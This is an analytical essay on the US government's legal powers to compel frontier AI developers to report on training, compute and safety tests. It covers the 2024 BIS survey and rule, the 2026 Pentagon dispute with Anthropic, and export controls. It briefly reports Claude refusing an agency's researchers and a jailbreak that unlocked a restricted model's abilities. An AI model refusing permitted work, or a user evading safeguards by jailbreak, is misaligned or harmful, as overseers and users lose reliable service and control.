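This kind of survey would be awkward for frontier AI because so few companies build the most advanced models. Total spending by 500 manufacturers reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but if five AI developers report their computing power and BIS publishes the total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the combined total for its four rivals. With only two developers, each would learn the other's exact figure. BIS would probably have to keep most of a frontier AI report secret, so the public would learn much less from it than from an ordinary assessment.

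Past assessments also described an industry at a single moment. This is adequate for aircraft parts, where production capacity changes slowly, but not for frontier AI. BIS could send developers a short questionnaire every three months, though repeated demands would burden them more and be more likely to attract a legal challenge.

Some objections to compulsory surveys long predate the debate about AI. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on their owners and workers. His statement does not bind later presidents or the courts.

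### Constitutional limits

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, applies to demands for a company's records, but courts give agencies much more freedom to make these demands than they give the police to search a home. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court let a labour official subpoena a newspaper company's records without first showing probable cause to believe that the company had broken the law.

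The usual test for whether an agency can demand information comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), decided seven months before Congress passed the Act. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said that the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

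A demand for the date, size and purpose of every training run above a stated amount of computing power would probably pass this test if it served a purpose under the Act. A demand for "all documents about AI safety" would be much easier to challenge because it could cover most of what some teams have written. Courts also consider how much work a demand creates. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court asked whether compliance would "unduly disrupt or seriously hinder" a company's normal operations.

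A company must also have a chance to object before it is punished. The Supreme Court stated this principle in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) and applied it in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which struck down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because a hotel owner who refused could be arrested without first seeing a neutral decision-maker. Section 705 satisfies this requirement fairly well for subpoenas, since the government has to go to court to enforce them. It would be riskier for the government to prosecute a company for ignoring a questionnaire before any judge had considered the company's objections.

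The Court also limited inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), holding that workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if a business refused to let them in. Inspectors can get such a warrant more easily than police investigating a crime, for example by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. A few heavily regulated trades, including gun dealing and mining, do not have this protection, but the Court has kept that list short, and it does not include AI development.

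Trade secrets do not give a company a general right to refuse an agency's demand, but the Constitution limits what the government can do with them afterwards. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Monsanto had given pesticide data to a federal agency while a statute guaranteed its confidentiality, and the Court held that breaking this guarantee could be a taking.

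The same argument could apply if a president published an AI developer's secrets under the exception in section 705(d). The government would reply that the exception is in the statute, so no company can expect absolute secrecy. But the developer's claim would be stronger than Monsanto's in one respect, because Monsanto chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell a product, whereas a company that receives a section 705 demand has no such choice. Even if the developer won, the usual remedy for a taking is compensation, which would not make the information secret again.

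### Does the power reach the model itself?

Officials can clearly demand information about a model, such as its size, the results of past tests and the rules for who may use it. They have a weaker claim to the model itself. Courts do not appear to have ruled on the question.

The best argument for access is the power to inspect "property". A model is a set of files that the company owns and stores on its premises. An inspector who may look at a machine in a factory can reasonably expect to see it running, and watching staff give a model tasks seems comparable. The government could also cite *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), in which the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air although no statute mentioned aerial photography. The Court reasoned that Congress does not have to list every technique open to an agency with investigatory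 power.

The argument becomes much weaker if officials want to take away a copy of the weights. They could then run the model as they liked, which is closer to acquiring property than to inspecting it. The original Act covered acquiring property in a separate title on requisition, which lapsed in 1953. Congress formally repealed that title in 2009, so a court may be reluctant to find the same power in section 705.

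Officials might instead call the weights a "record" and subpoena them. But the rules on records seem to be written for documents that people can read. For example, a company may avoid producing its original records away from where it keeps them by agreeing with the government on what they contain, which makes sense for an account book but hardly for a trillion numerical weights. The company could also argue that the government would learn nearly as much from supervised access, with far less risk of theft.

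Officials could therefore probably win no more in court than a supervised demonstration on the company's own computers. They would learn less from it than CAISI can when a developer cooperates, because a reluctant company might provide only a few hours of access and keep the safeguards on.

### Could officials order a company to run new tests?

If BIS asks a developer how many of 100 hacking tasks its newest model can complete, and the developer has never tested the model on them, an honest answer would be that it doesn't know. Officials would learn that the developer had not tested for this danger, which could be important, but not what the model can do.

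Supporters of a broader reading can point out that section 705 covers reports as well as existing records. The salt producers in *Morton Salt* had to prepare new reports, and survey recipients often have to calculate figures they do not normally keep. Running 100 automated tasks might take a developer less staff time than answering a long questionnaire about its suppliers, so it would seem odd if officials could require the questionnaire but not the tasks.

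Opponents can reply that calculating a figure from existing information is different from running an experiment. Congress has written testing powers into other laws when it wanted them. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency order manufacturers to test chemicals, and the Clean Air Act lets the agency require companies to install monitoring equipment and sample their emissions. Section 705 mentions information, reports, records, inspections and testimony, but not tests.

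The opponents have the better argument from the text, especially for long or expensive tests. A court might still accept a small test that closely resembled a survey question, such as running a supplied set of tasks and reporting the score. It would be less likely to accept an order to spend six months and several million dollars testing whether a model could help novices in a biology laboratory. Even if officials won, they would face the problem of weak elicitation, because the company would choose the prompts and tools for a test it did not want to run.

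Officials can obtain much of the same information more safely by demanding the results of every relevant test the company has already run, along with the prompts, tools and number of attempts. They can also require the company to keep records of future tests. They can then ask it to let CAISI run any missing tests.

### Is section 705 in force on 4 December 2026?

Section 705 is in force, and its next expiry date is a week away. Section 717 sets an end date for most of the Act, including section 705 and most of the rest of Title VII. The exceptions cover matters such as voluntary agreements between companies and reviews of foreign investment.

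Congress has recently renewed the Act for short periods. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and a law passed that November extended it to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December 2025, Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026 update). The latest extension, to 11 December 2026, is in section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding bill (Congressional Record, 1 September 2026). The President signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

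Congress does not appear to have changed the date since then. Representative Gary Palmer proposed a much longer extension, to 30 September 2031, in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), but the September law shows that Congress had not enacted such an extension by then. Lawmakers may now attach another renewal to a larger bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts that Congress will pass full-year funding, another stopgap that could run into January or March 2027, or a mix of the two. It also warns of a possible partial government shutdown.

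The power to demand information might continue even if Congress did not renew the Act in time. Section 705 gives the President this power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so it could last until 11 December 2028. A company could object that section 717 ends section 705 along with the rest of Title VII, and that officials cannot need information to administer an Act that has expired. The government could answer that this reading would leave the two-year period with no effect, and that parts of the Act would still be in force and need administering. The government would have a reasonable case, but a developer that wanted to delay its answers could raise the objection in court.

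## What happened when the Act was used to make AI developers report?

In October 2023 President Biden told the Commerce Department to use section 705 on AI developers. The department sent out a compulsory survey within three months, but it did not propose a permanent reporting rule until September 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. By then, companies had told the department about their training plans, computing clusters and safety tests. Officials have published almost nothing about what they learned.

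### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The order used this term for a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that does well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that somebody could easily modify to do well at them. Adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse these tasks, did not exempt a company from reporting.

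Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from tampering
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about any problems

Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested for one of these dangers had no results to report for it. Section 4.2 also set no waiting period, so a company could have reported its results and released the model the same day.

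Officials cannot measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as an interim test. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³. *The AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, relays an official's remark that existing models would fall below the general threshold but the next generation probably would not. The firm calculated that this threshold was about 318 times the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-3.

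Some Republicans saw this as the start of a licensing system. According to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers said the order "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that the department did not see it that way. The text supports Khan, because nothing in section 4.2 let officials block a release. But reporting could still have influenced releases, since a company that had just told the government about an alarming test result might well hesitate to release the model.

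### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. It chose the recipients itself, from companies it believed were developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. It already had general approval from the White House budget office for industrial surveys, which probably helped it move quickly.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and hand over the safety data for review. She did not say what the government might do with the data, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*.

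The fullest public account of what the government received is one sentence in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). It says that companies told the Commerce Department about their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they had for such training. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeats this almost word for word, so it adds no independent evidence. Neither document gives the number of companies, any specific test results, or an example of a decision that the reports influenced. Neither mentions how companies protected their model weights, which the order also covered.

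The training plans and cluster details were probably the most valuable part, because testing a finished model would not have revealed them. The test results were harder to use. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had committed to certain categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Officials therefore could not reliably compare scores between companies, which might have given their models different tools or a different number of attempts.

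The later proposal does not make clear how much BIS learned from the survey. Nearly eight months after the survey, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its thresholds. It cited a public database from the research group Epoch AI, instead of its own survey, to show that almost all existing models fell below the threshold. This could mean that the survey had gaps, but BIS also had to keep companies' answers confidential, so it may have known more than it could publish.

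### The proposed rule

On 9 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a proposal that would have replaced the one-off January survey with regular reports. The announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the survey as a pilot. BIS published the full proposal two days later as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

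The duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including universities. It would also have covered the foreign branches of American companies, so a developer could not have avoided reporting by training its model through an overseas office.

Either of two activities would have triggered a report, as would a plan to begin one within six months:

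- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and connections faster than 300 gigabits a second

BIS's minimum connection speed was higher than the order's 100 gigabits a second, so it would have excluded some slower clusters. BIS also dropped the order's condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not have avoided the rule by splitting a cluster between linked buildings. It planned to deal with biological models in a separate survey.

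Reporting would have begun with an email and continued with questions from BIS:

| Step | What the company would do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell BIS about covered activities, including any planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Main questions | Answer BIS's detailed questions | 30 days |
| Corrections | Complete an incomplete notification or answer | 14 days after BIS asks |
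| Clarifications | Answer follow-up questions | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| No further activity | Confirm each quarter that there is nothing to report | For seven quarters |

The questions would have covered the order's three subjects (training, weights and red-team results) and anything else about a model's safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS could also have asked about other topics. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, points out that this would have let it change its questions as AI developed. But companies could not have known in advance what they would have to disclose.

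BIS estimated that compliance would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a little over eight weeks' work for one person. Bullock describes the rule as requiring little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months, which is true of the notifications but not of the detailed answers. Even so, eight weeks of one employee's time is a small burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

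### What the 10²⁶ threshold would have caught

A developer can estimate a training run's total operations by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation) and the run's length in seconds.

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs:

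100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

It therefore reaches the threshold after:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

After 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶. The same cluster would pass the order's lower threshold for biological models in about 42 minutes.

The test for clusters was based on theoretical speed, regardless of utilisation. This cluster's maximum is exactly 10²⁰ operations a second, and the rule covered clusters above that figure, so adding one more chip would have made the cluster reportable.

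A company can do this sum before training starts, so a computing threshold lets the government hear about a model months before anyone can test it. But the threshold would have missed some capable models. If the developer used only 30,000 of these chips for 90 days, the run would total about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, 7 per cent below the threshold. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to stay just under the threshold deliberately, as Nvidia had done when it designed chips to fall just below an export limit.

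Developers also find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a new method cuts the requirement to a quarter, the 90-day run takes about 23 days and 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer no longer has to report the model, even though it is just as capable. A company can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the cost.

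The proposed rule counted fine-tuning as training, but not the computing power a finished model uses to work through a problem. BIS did not explain how to treat a model trained in stages. Two stages of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each would together exceed the order's threshold of 10²⁶, which applied to the total used to train a model. The proposed rule applied to a "training run", so a company might have argued that neither stage reached the threshold.

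Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, had warned in January 2024 that a model could be dangerous without passing a computing threshold. BIS could have changed the threshold, but it was likely to face pressure both to raise and to lower it. BIS suggested that updates might limit how many more companies had to report as computing power grew, which implies raising the threshold, but it would have needed to lower it to catch models trained by more efficient methods.

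The quarterly timetable left another gap, because a company could have nearly finished training a model before it had to tell BIS. Suppose a company decided on 16 April, the day after a notification was due, to train a new model, and started a 90-day run on 17 April. It would not have had to notify BIS until 15 July, one day before the run finished, and BIS might not have received detailed answers until mid-August. Companies usually plan large runs well ahead, so this would have been rare. But it could have happened when a developer suddenly changed its plans, which is when officials would most have wanted to know.

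### The comments and the end of the order

None of the leading AI companies that commented on the proposal opposed mandatory reporting in principle, according to Bullock. Anthropic asked for reports every six months instead of every three, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI, a phrase from section 4.2. The limit on use might have stopped officials from using the reports to prepare wider regulation.

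The companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so they may not have thought a legal duty was worth contesting, even if they disliked it.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected to the whole scheme, arguing that the Act was for emergencies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had made a similar point to Raimondo at a budget hearing in June. In *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), the foundation complains that she answered by listing other uses of the Act, such as for semiconductors, instead of defending this one.

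Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended rule soon unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service. The comment period had closed 101 days earlier. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. A proposed rule is not binding, so the quarterly reports never began. Even if BIS had finished the rule by the end of 2024, the first notifications would have been due on 15 January, five days before Trump revoked the order.

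The survey took 88 days from the signing of the order, but the rule was still unfinished after 448 days. This suggests a government in a hurry should start with a survey. The main advantage of a finished rule is that it is harder to undo. BIS would probably have needed a new regulation to repeal it, although officials could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime.

After Trump revoked Order 14110, the Commerce Department was no longer instructed to collect reports but still had the power to do so, because that power comes from Section 705 and a 2012 order delegating it to the department. A later president could therefore send out another survey without a new law from Congress. Trump's June 2026 order, which set up the current pre-release reviews, revived some of the same tasks on a voluntary basis.

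By contrast, the voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with the AI Safety Institute in 2024 survived the change of president. They outlasted the compulsory scheme, even though the companies could legally have refused the testing. A voluntary arrangement that both sides find useful can last longer than a legal duty that the next president doesn't want.

### Does safety reporting belong in a production law?

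No court ruled on whether the Act allowed any of this. Bullock thought that probably only a company subject to the requirements could have sued, and the leading developers showed no interest in suing. The same legal arguments would come up again if another president tried this approach.

The most detailed criticism comes from Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. She accepts that section 705 is broadly worded, but notes that officials can use it only to enforce or administer the Act. In her reading, the Act is meant to secure the goods and services the country's defence needs. Presidents have used it for things like pipelines, minerals and ventilators, whereas AI was not in short supply. She suspects that the reports would mainly have helped officials write future regulations.

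One of her objections does not apply to section 4.2. She argues that the order was concerned with ethical development, the labelling of AI content and discrimination, which have little to do with defence. Those aims come from other parts of the order. The stated purpose of section 4.2 was to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available, including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure.

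Bullock replies that Congress has defined national defence broadly and that nothing in the Act limits BIS to one-off surveys. He adds that presidents of both parties have used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas in 2000–2001 and stopping Chinese companies from buying stakes in American chip makers. Those cases relied on other powers in the Act, so they show how broad its purposes have become, but not how much information officials can demand. Jamie Baker, a former federal judge whom Bullock quotes, expected controversy if the government used section 705 on AI companies, but called the section "clearly written" and the authority it gives "strong".

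### Is the link to defence supply real?

BIS devoted much of its proposal to this question. It argued that makers of military equipment, satellites and security software already used AI and would need the most advanced models to keep up with foreign competitors. BIS said the government therefore had to know how many American companies were building such models, and whether it should support the development of particular kinds. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use and secure against sabotage, and what weapons an enemy might build with them.

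Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, told contractors that officials might use the answers to decide which models were secure enough to buy and which gaps in the industry to help fill. The link between frontier models and defence has become much stronger since 2024, when BIS had to argue mainly from the models' potential military uses. The Department of Defense now buys them directly and has used one to help choose targets.

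The connection to defence is clearest for training plans, computing clusters and security, because these affect whether the military will have models it can rely on. It is less clear for a test of whether a model could influence "real or virtual events", although BIS could argue that an enemy might use the same ability. The part of the rule that let BIS ask about anything related to safety would have been the easiest to challenge, since some of the answers might have had no plausible use in defence.

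Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, read the power more narrowly, as a way to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that the Act is an unlikely basis for compulsory vetting of AI models. But their main concern is a government demand for the model itself, which would require a company to give up much more than it does by reporting on its own tests.

### Does so large a question need Congress?

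Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to let an agency decide a matter of great economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly given it that power. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power to push electricity generation away from coal.

Mehra thinks a court might apply it to AI reporting. She argues that compliance could be expensive and delay new products, but acknowledges that cost figures were not readily available. She notes that state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, which she takes as a sign that Congress had yet to deal with the issue.

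The proposed rule was probably too modest for this argument to succeed. If each of the 5,000 hours cost $500, the industry would have spent $2.5 million a year. The rule did not require anyone to delay a release or change a model, and section 705 expressly mentions reports. The doctrine would be a much bigger obstacle if a president used the same Act to require licences for new models.

Mehra's own proposals show that she would accept some compulsory reports. She thinks courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign enemies. She would want the order to have a concrete link to defence, address specific threats and serve tangible military needs. BIS's proposal came fairly close to this with its questions about biological weapons and software exploits. Mehra would still have objected to the computing threshold and the burden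 of disclosure, which she believes would slow American developers in their competition with China.

### Do compulsory reports burden free speech?

A company could have challenged the reporting requirement in court under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Mehra does not raise this objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided a week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. The social media company X had challenged the law, which required platforms to report how they defined and dealt with content such as hate speech.

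BIS's reports would have been easier to defend than California's, partly because BIS would have kept developers' answers confidential, whereas California published the platforms' reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to a requirement that an investment manager report its holdings to the financial regulator. Much of what BIS wanted was similarly factual, such as the size of a training run or a test score.

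BIS would have had a weaker case for requiring answers if it had asked companies for opinions. Its list of topics included "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and a developer could have objected to being forced to describe its own product as a threat. BIS could have avoided most of this problem by asking only for the tests the company had run and their results, and having its own analysts decide how worrying the results were.

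## What do governments learn when they press companies instead of issuing a legal demand?

The Trump administration has put heavy pressure on AI developers without using section 705. In 2026 it threatened to make Anthropic supply its model on the military's terms. It also shut the company out of defence work and restricted foreign access to its newest models. Through such pressure, officials can get information they never formally requested, but they can also lose access to a model or give companies reasons to disclose less.

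### Ordering a company to supply

Section 705 lets officials make a company answer questions. Title I of the same Act lets them decide part of what the company sells, and to whom. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the Title I powers, which compare with a survey as follows:

| Power | What the government can require | A possible use with an AI developer |
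|---|---|---|
| Survey (section 705) | Answers, records and testimony | Report the size of the next training run |
| Priority (Title I) | Work on a government order before any other | Serve the military first when computing power is short |
| Compelled acceptance (Title I) | A contract the company would rather refuse | Sell to an agency it has turned away |
| Allocation (Title I) | Materials, services and facilities, on conditions the President sets | Provide the model on terms the military writes |

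A company that answers a survey can keep running its business as before, but under a Title I order it may have to take on work it objects to, and it faces criminal penalties if it refuses. Rozenshtein calls the step from Biden's reporting requirement to Title I "an enormous escalation".

Officials regularly use the priority power, including for software, but the other Title I powers are largely untested. According to Jamie Baker, a former judge, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since.

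Officials could learn something from a supply order by testing whatever the company delivered. They would probably learn less than they do from a willing supplier, because a developer forced to supply its model would have little reason to show them how to get the best out of it.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified US networks. It refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the department originally agreed to those limits. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy required staff to add "any lawful use" wording to all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company dropped its limits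 by 27 February.

The department's main argument was about reliability. It feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and it had some evidence for this. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic was defending limits that it had held since entering the defence market and that its customer had accepted.

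Whether Title I could have settled the matter depends on what the government would have ordered. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that Claude's weights and capabilities would be unchanged and that the allocation power lets the President set the conditions of sale. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it sells nobody a Claude without them. The regulations support Anthropic on this point because they let a company, by default, reject an order for something it does not supply. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who analysed the 2024 reporting rule, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

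The government would have had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge rejected one of those attempts. The FBI relied on a much weaker statute, but Anthropic could also have argued that training a model is protected speech because it expresses the developer's values, a question the courts have yet to settle.

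Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's mind. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Anthropic still refused, and the government then moved to exclude Claude from defence work. Rozenshtein points out that this exclusion is hard to reconcile with a Title I order, which assumes that the military cannot do without a product.

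### The supply-chain-risk designation

President Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth made a determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove all Anthropic products and barred contractors from using them in the department's work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department also designated the company under 10 U.S.C. § 3252.

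Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside the designation made under section 3252. That law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the court held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary. The judge also found that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

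On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that this includes Anthropic training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. It saw no connection between the company's public advocacy and its exclusion.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, since it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. National Law Review adds that even ordinary software updates could now count as a risk, since a supplier could use them to change a product.

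The majority also ruled that a chance to object after the exclusion satisfied Anthropic's constitutional right to a hearing, given the department's need to act quickly. A company that receives a section 705 subpoena, by contrast, can take its objections to a judge before complying.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote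 that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion remains in force unless the court decides otherwise.

### What the department stopped learning

The department gave up the supplier with the most experience in classified work. The department probably had a better record of how Claude behaved in that work than it had for any competitor's model, but that record will go out of date as Anthropic releases new models. The department has presumably also lost the forecasts of upcoming risks that Anthropic owed it under the July 2025 award.

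Removing Claude was an opportunity to learn where the military depended on it. Hegseth chose a "clean break" instead of a system-by-system review, which the appeals court accepted would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. But a review would also have shown which tasks Claude did well and which of its refusals had caused trouble. In September, around six months after the order, the department was still preparing to move its last classified work to other models, which suggests that Claude was harder to replace than the 180-day deadline implied.

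The department may also learn less about Claude from its contractors. The ban covers products that they use "as part of the performance of" a contract, and it is unclear whether that includes accounting software with Claude built in. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. Those firms would then have no recent experience with Claude to share.

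The rest of the government kept more of its access. The appeals court's ruling does not bar civilian agencies from buying Claude, and Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI continued throughout the dispute. The likely result is that officials can still measure what Anthropic's newest models can do in tests but have little evidence of how they perform in military use.

### The termination clause in Memorandum 11

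Three months after the designation, President Trump instructed defence and intelligence agencies, in section 3(b) of Memorandum 11, to end contracts with any company that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies. These include the ban on materially changing a model without the government's approval, so a vendor that twice tightened a safety filter without asking might lose its contracts.

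The clause's exception for testing, which lasts up to a year, would probably not undo a FASCSA exclusion like Anthropic's, because the exclusion rests on a separate legal authority. Where the exception did apply, the agency could still test the model on set tasks, but it would no longer get logs of thousands of staff using it on real work. The company would also have to agree to the testing, and a supplier that had just lost its main contracts might offer only its public product. After a year, the agency would need another way to get access.

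The clause could also discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes. If each admission that a model has changed counts towards the "repeated" conduct that ends a contract, a vendor has a reason to describe a borderline change as routine maintenance. There is no public evidence that a vendor has done this, but an agency could reduce the temptation by treating promptly reported changes more leniently than those it discovers itself.

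### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person, including its own foreign staff in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored access on 1 July.

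*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN, 2026) reports that the order followed Amazon's warning that a jailbreak gave Fable's users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses. If that is right, officials had learned about a problem across the industry but acted against only the company whose product Amazon had reported.

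Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the Commerce Department gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export regulation also lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

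The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the second ground some factual basis. But it knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person. The department had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

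The department's best reply may be that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Part of the export rules exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of copying a model shouldn't make its answers one. On 23 June, one of Anthropic's customers sued over the order, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

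Anthropic regained access in two stages. On 26 June the department let it provide Mythos 5 to selected organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 by some reports. The controls on both models ended on 30 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". He also said publicly that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

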